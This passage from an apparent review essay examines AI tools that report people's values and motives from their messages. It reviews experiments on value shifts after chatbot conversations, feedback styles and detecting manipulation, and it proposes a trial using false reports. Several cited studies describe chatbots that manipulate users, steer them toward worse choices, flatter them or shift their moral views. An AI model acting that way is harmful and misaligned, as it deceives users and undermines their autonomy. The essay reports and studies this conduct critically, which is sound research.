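- **Misrepresentation.** Participants rated 22 conclusions as both inaccurate and uncomfortable. The tool had taken a detail in a job advertisement that one person pasted into ChatGPT as a fact about that person, and had turned another's one-off request into a habit.
- **Overstepping.** Of the 166 conclusions that participants considered accurate, 23 struck them as not useful for the system to have. Someone who used ChatGPT mainly for work saw no need for it to remember anything about family.
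- **Surprise.** Conclusions that people found intrusive but unsurprising averaged 3.17 for comfort. Those that were both intrusive and surprising averaged only 1.74. "Oh, my God, it knows," said a woman whose chats had led the tool to infer that she might be socially isolated.

These reactions look much milder than the response to IAT results, but the comparison is unfair because most of the conclusions were not accusations and everyone in the study had volunteered to have an AI system go through their chats. "Interested" may also describe how people feel about any new tool, and no comparison group tried a different one. Only the participants judged accuracy, so, as with the IAT, low ratings could come from real errors or from a wish that the conclusion were false. At least some participants could judge accuracy separately from whether they liked a conclusion, because they rated 15 conclusions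 as accurate and still disliked them.

Participants also cared about who would use the conclusions. Their average comfort was 3.75 if the AI company used the conclusions to improve later conversations, but 2.58 if advertisers used them. One participant feared that advertisers could learn of a person's recurring problems and exploit them, and Yun and colleagues warn of something similar.

### What conversation with an AI does on its own

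If people's stated values change after an AI tells them about themselves, what it told them may not be the cause. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) describes a preregistered experiment in which people's value priorities shifted after a short conversation with an AI that told them nothing about themselves.

In each of three rounds, 200 American adults read a real request for advice, wrote a reply and filled in a different third of the 57-item questionnaire. The requests set personal interests against obligations to others. One person, for example, wondered whether to take a better job in another city when their partner liked the city they lived in. Before replying in the second round, 150 of the participants discussed the request for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had told the AI to help people think, but not to recommend an action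 or advocate any values. The other 50 read a fixed text that an AI had written about the same considerations.

The main outcome was how much more weight people gave to personal values than to social ones:

personal focus = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) ÷ 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) ÷ 10

Self-enhancement covers values such as achievement and power, conservation covers security and tradition, and self-transcendence covers concern for others. The multipliers are the numbers of questionnaire items, and each score is relative to the person's average answer. A positive result means personal values come first.

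All the groups started out slightly on the social side. After the conversations, personal focus rose by 0.43 points (0.51 standard deviations) with ChatGPT, 0.38 (0.46) with Claude and 0.31 (0.37) with Gemini, compared with the group that read the fixed text. The shifts came mainly from higher self-enhancement scores, and people did not rate concern for others much lower than before. In the third round, when nobody used AI, the differences from the comparison group had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08 points. How highly people rated the AI did not predict how far their values moved.

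It is unclear what caused the shift. Rahman and colleagues suggest that it reflects a Western, individualistic slant that other researchers have found in the output of commercial models, but they did not test whether the AI's replies caused the shift. The conversations also took almost four minutes longer than reading the text. And people who write out their thoughts about someone's career may start to think more about success, whoever they are talking to. A comparison group that discussed the requests with another person would have helped to show whether the AI's replies mattered.

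Whatever the cause, the shift is large enough to be mistaken for the effect of a report. Suppose the Italian teacher discusses her profile with an AI, which tells her that achievement matters more to her than she admits. She then rates achievement higher on a questionnaire. She may have done so because she accepted the AI's report. But if her conversation works like those in the experiment, her rating might have risen as much without any mention of her profile.

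The profile could also come from such a shift. Rahman and colleagues warn that a profile taken just after a conversation with an AI may partly reflect priorities that the conversation brought to mind. If the teacher fills in a questionnaire while those priorities are still on her mind, her answers will seem to confirm the profile, even though both reflect the same temporary state. This is less likely to affect *Value Faces* because it uses messages between people. It is more likely to affect a profile built from chats with Day, although nobody has shown that the shift builds up over a month of conversations.

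Waiting before measuring values again would remove an effect that fades within minutes, but some effects of conversation last longer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which Rahman and colleagues cite, five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgments still affected those judgments two weeks later, while neutral chats had no effect. An AI that argues for its account of someone's values might therefore change that person's mind for a while even if the account is false.

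### What these studies could not detect

| Study | What participants received | Comparison group | When researchers measured values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koo and colleagues | Profiles from their own messages | None | Before the profiles only |
| Yun and colleagues | An AI's answers to a values questionnaire | None | Before the AI's answers only |
| Monteiro and colleagues | Personal conclusions from their ChatGPT history | None | Not at all |
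| Rahman and colleagues | A conversation, with no report about them | Fixed AI text | Before, just after and one task later |

The three studies that gave people reports about themselves can show how people reacted, but not whether their values changed. The one study that measured values more than once gave people no reports. None of the four studies randomly assigned people to receive true or false reports, so we can't tell whether users changed their minds because a report was accurate or because it seemed plausible.

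Yun and colleagues came closest to using false reports in another part of their interviews. Participants read answers to personal questions that an AI had written in their name, and rated from 1 to 6 how much each answer was like them. Answers based on their chats averaged 4.83, those based on a random set of values 3.70, and those based on the opposite of their own views 2.27. Participants did not know the answers had these different sources. They could tell the answers apart, but those based on random values scored slightly above the middle of the scale. The ratings also depended on whether an answer sounded like the person, which gave the AI that had their chats an advantage. Nobody presented the random answers to participants as a finding about them, so the results don't show how many would have believed such a finding.

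Another controlled experiment, *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), showed some participants their own questionnaire results beside a set of values attributed to an AI. Others saw only the AI's values, or none. The experiment examined how much people then relied on the AI when writing, but it did not examine whether seeing their own results changed what they valued.

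The lack of long follow-ups matters because values can take years to change. One woman in the *Value Faces* study saw her universalism rise over several years of chats with friends. She linked this to going to college, where she stopped considering herself right-leaning and came to consider herself a leftist. This looks like value revision, but it happened before she had seen any profile. Messages written after a report might show a similar change, but they would be harder to interpret. For example, the woman who planned to check her messages for apologies would probably score higher on self-direction next time, whether or not she had come to value it more.

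## Designing and testing AI tools that report motives

None of the studies of AI value profiles compared one way of reporting a motive with another, so anyone who builds such a tool has to borrow from experiments on other kinds of feedback. Suppose the Italian teacher lets an AI tool read a year of her work messages, and it finds that she often gives way to the head teacher. A poor report might read:

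> You value the approval of people in authority more than you value your pupils. You may not realise this, but your messages make it clear. You also care little about tradition.

A better report of the same motive might read:

> You disagreed with the head teacher about a pupil in 11 conversations, and dropped the point after her first reply in 8 of them. With other colleagues, you dropped it in 4 of 12. You can open all 23 conversations. You may have wanted to keep her approval. She may also have persuaded you, or you may have continued the discussion in person. The messages fit the first explanation slightly better, but the evidence is weak. Your messages don't show whether you think her approval ought to matter, and they contain too little about tradition to support any conclusion about it. Does this match what you remember? You can correct or delete any part of it.

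The poor report is harsher, but its main fault is inferring her motive from her actions, and her values from that motive, without evidence for either step.

### Evidence for each design choice

Before showing the report, the tool could ask the teacher to guess what it contains. Hahn and Gawronski's participants admitted more bias after predicting their scores, although attending to their reactions worked just as well. A written guess also gives her a record of what she thought beforehand, which people often misremember once they have changed their minds. But she might defend her guess because she has committed to it. Koo's participants judged statements about themselves before they saw their profiles, but no group skipped that step, so the study can't show whether it helped.

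Links to the original messages have better support. In the study by Koo and colleagues, links helped some users catch the model's mistakes and reminded others of things they had forgotten. But links can mislead if the tool picks only examples that fit its claim. If the teacher gave way in 2 percent of 400 conversations for no particular reason, the tool could still show her eight examples. A better report therefore gives totals and includes the conversations in which she held her ground.

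More messages don't always help to choose between explanations. If the teacher would drop a point as often when persuaded as when anxious for approval, even a thousand conversations with the head couldn't show which explanation was right. Her conversations with other colleagues are more informative, because she has less reason to seek their approval. But if she treated everyone alike, a difference as large as 8 of 11 against 4 of 12 would still arise by chance about one time in ten.

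It is unclear whether readers make good use of stated confidence. Stated confidence can help only if it is calibrated, so that about 70 percent of claims marked "70 percent likely" are true. Developers can check claims about conduct against messages the model has not read, but they have no similar way to check claims about motives. A plain word such as "weak" may therefore be more honest than a percentage.

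The case for leaving out topics that never came up is based more on probability than on experiments, since most people who care about national security would not mention it in a month of casual chat. The only drawback of marking these topics "no data" is that the user's chart looks incomplete.

The tool should also distinguish between what moves a person and what she values. Devine's students could expect biased reactions from themselves without thinking that they should react that way, and the researchers learned this only because they asked about both. The tool should likewise let the teacher say that she gives way to the head and wishes she didn't. Asking whether a motive *ought* to move her may lead her to form a view on the spot, but it would still be her own view.

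Letting users contest a tool's claims about their motives is useful partly because their objections help show which claims are false. In the Argentine election experiment, an objection was better evidence that an answer was false than agreement was that it was true. The tool therefore shouldn't treat an objection as a sign of denial. Developers also shouldn't train it to win agreement. People find a test more valid when it flatters them, so a model trained on users' approval would probably learn to report flattering motives.

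### Politeness and forced reflection

In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) compared three styles of chatbot feedback in an online experiment with 158 Americans. Participants imagined being someone about to ignore good advice, such as a person with high blood pressure planning a fast-food dinner, and told a chatbot about the plan. The chatbot replied bluntly ("You should not..."), politely, or with "verbal leakage", in which it seemed to let a criticism slip and then softened it. Each participant went through two scenarios with the same style.

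| | Blunt | Polite | Verbal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger (1–7) | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom (1–7) | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Persuasiveness (1–7) | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Answers describing a change of plan | 11% | 33% | 22% |

Blunt feedback made some people want to do the opposite, a response psychologists call reactance. One participant wrote that it "made me want to watch TV just to spite the algorithm", while admitting that the algorithm was right. Several people found polite feedback bland or thought they would forget it.

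Politeness may not explain the whole effect. In the published examples, the polite messages often gave a reason, such as a smaller carbon footprint, while the blunt ones only gave orders. The comparison of intentions also treats each person's two answers as if they came from different people, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. Participants were also defending an imagined dinner, which doesn't threaten their self-respect.

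Even if the results carry over to reports about motives, designers should prefer the style that best helps people tell true reports from false ones over the most persuasive style. Polite wording would presumably make a false report easier to accept too. Cox and colleagues didn't test which style best helps people tell the difference, but they cite earlier work in which adding "but you are free" to a direct request made it less threatening than even a polite one. Designers could easily include a reminder that the teacher can reject the report.

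Another approach is to make people stop and write down their thoughts. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested this as a defence against manipulation in a preregistered experiment with 150 people. Participants used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The chatbot tried to steer them at ten set points, and at one it warmly recommended a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. For some participants, an animated dog barked whenever separate software detected manipulation.

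People who got no help went along with the chatbot 71.7 percent of the time. A dismissible warning lowered this to 53.7 percent. When the warning also required a written reply, compliance was 63.0 percent, which did not differ significantly from either of the other rates. Teaching other participants about the tactics beforehand did not significantly reduce compliance, with or without a writing exercise. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm from writing, but its results don't support making reflection compulsory.

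This seems to conflict with the negotiation experiment in which listing the weaknesses of one's own case helped people settle. The results may differ because the negotiators had to find particular facts, whereas the chatbot users had to respond to an alarm that kept interrupting them. If so, a motive report might work better with one specific question, such as whether the teacher can remember standing up to the head, than with a required reflection after every claim.

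The experiment also suggests that a test of such a tool should measure people's choices as well as their own reports of what they learned. The plain warning changed people's choices without making them report more awareness of manipulation, and 80 percent of participants never flagged a manipulative message. A tool could likewise help people who don't feel they have learned anything, or seem useful to people it doesn't help.

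### A trial with true and false reports

To find out whether an accurate report changes the values people endorse, researchers could randomly assign participants to four groups and have everyone spend the same time with the same AI:

| Group | What participants do |
|---|---|
| True report | Discuss a claim about their values that their messages support |
| False report | Discuss an equally plausible claim that their messages don't support |
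| Conversation | Discuss the past year, with no claims about their motives or values |
| Prediction | Guess what a profile would show, but never see one |

The trial could run as follows:

1. A week before the session, everyone fills in a values questionnaire and uploads their messages.
2. The software prepares two claims about every participant, whatever their group. Each claim is that the person gives some value more weight than their questionnaire suggests. Independent readers check that the true and false claims sound equally plausible.
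3. Participants attend the session, and the software shows a claim only to the two report groups.
4. Just afterwards, everyone rates their values again. They also rate how much each of several motives influences them and how much it *should*.
5. At least four weeks later, everyone repeats the ratings and divides a real bonus between causes that reflect different values.

Preparing both claims for everyone lets researchers separate the effect of seeing a claim from changes that would have happened anyway. Someone who carelessly underrated achievement will probably rate it higher next time, whatever an AI tells her. The conversation group will include similar people, for whom the software prepared the same kind of claim but didn't show it to them, so researchers can subtract that change. "True" here means only that the messages support the claim. Researchers could also check whether the claim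 fits messages the model hasn't read.

If only the true report moved people's values, its accuracy would seem to matter. If both reports moved them equally, receiving a report would be enough, whether or not it was accurate. A similar shift in the prediction group would suggest that thinking about the question is enough. The conversation group is essential because, in Rahman's experiment, ten minutes with an AI moved value scores by up to half a standard deviation without any report.

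Even if the true report has a lasting effect, participants may have adopted the report instead of revising their values. To distinguish the two, researchers could ask participants at the end how important the value was to them last year and how important it should be from now on. Someone who adopted the report would raise her rating for last year, while someone who revised her values would change only her rating for the future. The rating for last year depends on memory, so researchers should compare it with the original questionnaire.

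The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent significance level, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For d = 0.3, n = 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.09, or about 175 per group and 700 in all. If a fifth of participants dropped out before the last questionnaire, researchers would have to recruit about 875.

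That number suits a comparison between a report and no report. The effects of true and false reports might differ by much less, and detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people, or about 700 per group. Adjusting for scores on the first questionnaire would reduce both numbers, by roughly half if people's scores correlated at .7 from one time to the next.

### False reports that may not wear off

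To measure lasting effects, researchers would have to let some people believe something false about themselves for weeks. In Strandberg's experiments, answers falsely presented to people as their own still influenced their political attitudes a week later. Telling people the truth at the end might not undo the effect, since Valins found that people kept their preferences after learning that the heartbeats they had heard, supposedly their own, were fake.

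Several precautions would reduce the risk. The consent form could warn that some reports will be wrong. This would make everyone more sceptical, but it would affect both report groups alike. Researchers could limit false claims to mild matters, such as valuing novelty more than one thought, and exclude prejudice, cruelty and mental illness. At the end, they could show participants their original answers, explain how false reports can persuade, and then measure their values again to check that the effect has gone.

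If false reports are restricted to mild claims, true reports must be too. Otherwise, the trial couldn't separate the effect of a report's accuracy from the effect of its unpleasantness. With only mild reports, the results might not apply to the motives that people most want to hide.

A trial without deception could answer part of the question. Most people's messages would support several claims about their motives, and researchers could show each person one at random. If people's values moved towards whichever claim they saw, the report would have caused the change. But the trial couldn't show whether a false claim would have done the same. It would make sense to start with this trial and use false reports only if true ones have an effect worth explaining.

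### Who decides that a motive is a flaw

A teacher who gives way to the head of her school may be timid, or she may be saving her influence for the cases that matter most. Calling her deference a bias makes that judgment for her. Cusimano and Lombrozo's participants often approved of motives that a psychologist might want to correct, and a tool can't determine from people's messages whether they are wrong to approve of their motives.

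The makers of the most widely used AI models have published rules that bear on the design of such tools. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five underlying values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

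Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning that applies almost directly to motive reports, against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out that a user could regret an angry email, and may help her reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of her decision as a decision she has already made. The better report follows this rule because it leaves the last step to the teacher.

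Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, takes a similar position in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). The company writes that acceptable forms of reliance on Claude are those a person "would endorse on reflection". It rejects flattery and manipulation, but also paternalism and moralising, and doesn't want Claude to assume too much about what a user "really" wants.

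Both documents describe what the companies intend. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Askell and colleagues make a similar admission about Claude.

Both also appeal to what a person would think after reflecting, which can depend on how the person reflects. Writing down reasons for a value can change how highly people rate it, and so can a short conversation with an AI. If the teacher reflects with the help of the model that wrote her report, her conclusion may depend on which considerations it raised. She could reach a different conclusion alone, or with a friend who knows the head teacher. A designer can reduce this problem by having the tool present the evidence and then stop.

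### Flattery and dependence

Users find it hard to guard against flattery. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral. Participants readily noticed invasions of privacy and signs of a commercial agenda, but often missed flattery or took it for normal chatbot behaviour. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment, people flagged only 4 percent of the flattering messages and went along with 77 percent of them, more than for any other tactic. If a tool tells a user "You care more about others than you admit", the claim is pleasant to read and the user has little reason to check the messages it is based on. A tool should therefore apply the same standard of evidence to flattering claims as to unflattering ones.

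If the teacher asks the tool after every meeting whether she was being honest or merely agreeable, she might also stop examining her own motives and get worse at noticing them. Askell and colleagues distinguish a person who just wants a piece of code from one who wants to learn to program, and many users of a motive tool would be more like the second. Developers could test whether the tool is teaching users anything by asking them to predict each new report. If it is, their predictions should become more accurate and they should need the tool less often, though a company that charges by the month could lose subscribers as a result.

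### Motive profiles as a means of persuasion

A profile that helps the teacher understand herself would also help someone sell her things. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite evidence that AI is more persuasive in conversation when it has information about the person. They also describe a shopping experiment in which fewer than one person in four noticed that a chatbot was promoting sponsored products. Labelling the products "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence, so disclosure alone is unlikely to protect people whose motives an advertiser knows.

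Keeping the profile away from advertisers would be safer. Poonsiriwong and colleagues argue for monitoring software that is independent of the chatbot company and could eventually run on the user's device, although their prototype ran on a server. This arrangement would also suit a tool that reports motives.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company not to let its models be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 revision left such commitments unchanged. The spec doesn't define when a well-aimed advertisement becomes manipulation.

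The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads her to a decision she would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A company that falsely told the teacher she had a hidden ambition, in order to sell her a cheap course, would be deceiving her, but the harm might be too small for the ban to apply. A company that accurately identified her ambition and appealed to it would probably be even less likely to break the rule. Shi and colleagues observe that policy frameworks such as the Act often treat manipulation broadly, without listing the ways it can occur in conversation.

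The Act also bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. This seems to stop a school from making teachers wear a device that reads stress from their skin. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a heartbeat. Software that infers a teacher's motives from the text of her messages probably falls outside that definition, even though it could reveal more about her. Data protection and other laws may still restrict it.

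### The case for such tools, and the case against

Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, make the most direct case for such tools. They propose personal moral advisers built from language models trained on a person's writing or other information about them. Unlike a general adviser, which has to assume some moral theory, a personal one could start from the user's own values and follow them as they change. Giubilini and colleagues think the models could give people self-knowledge by making their values explicit. The models could also support "self-creation" by helping people think about who they want to be and how to become that person.

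Even a person who wants to be fair can't correct an influence she doesn't know about. Some evidence supports this, such as the change in the grades Italian teachers gave after they saw their own Implicit Association Test results. The KNOW-THYSELF project, listed in the European Commission's research database CORDIS, starts from the same idea. It aims to encourage moral behaviour by helping people understand their own moral character, which many overestimate.

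But the benefits depend on accuracy, and nobody has shown that a model can identify motives reliably from messages. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* treats the feasibility of personalised moral insight as uncertain. An inaccurate tool could do more harm than no tool, because people may change to fit a false description. Even an accurate one could lead them to overcorrect, as some of the Italian teachers may have done.

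Another problem is that people try to change who they are. A model trained on the teacher's past messages is based on how she used to behave, so if she has recently decided to stand up to the head, it will still describe someone she is trying not to be. The tool could instead measure her against the person she hopes to become. But people's ideals are often vague, change over time and sometimes conflict, so the software would have to fill in the gaps, which would mean choosing some of her values for her.

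The case for a tool that helps people remember is therefore much stronger than the case for one that gives moral advice. A list of the 11 disagreements and their outcomes would give the teacher most of the useful information in the report, even if the report were wrong about her motives. The list would also reveal something about the head teacher, who wrote half of the messages and never agreed to let an AI read them.
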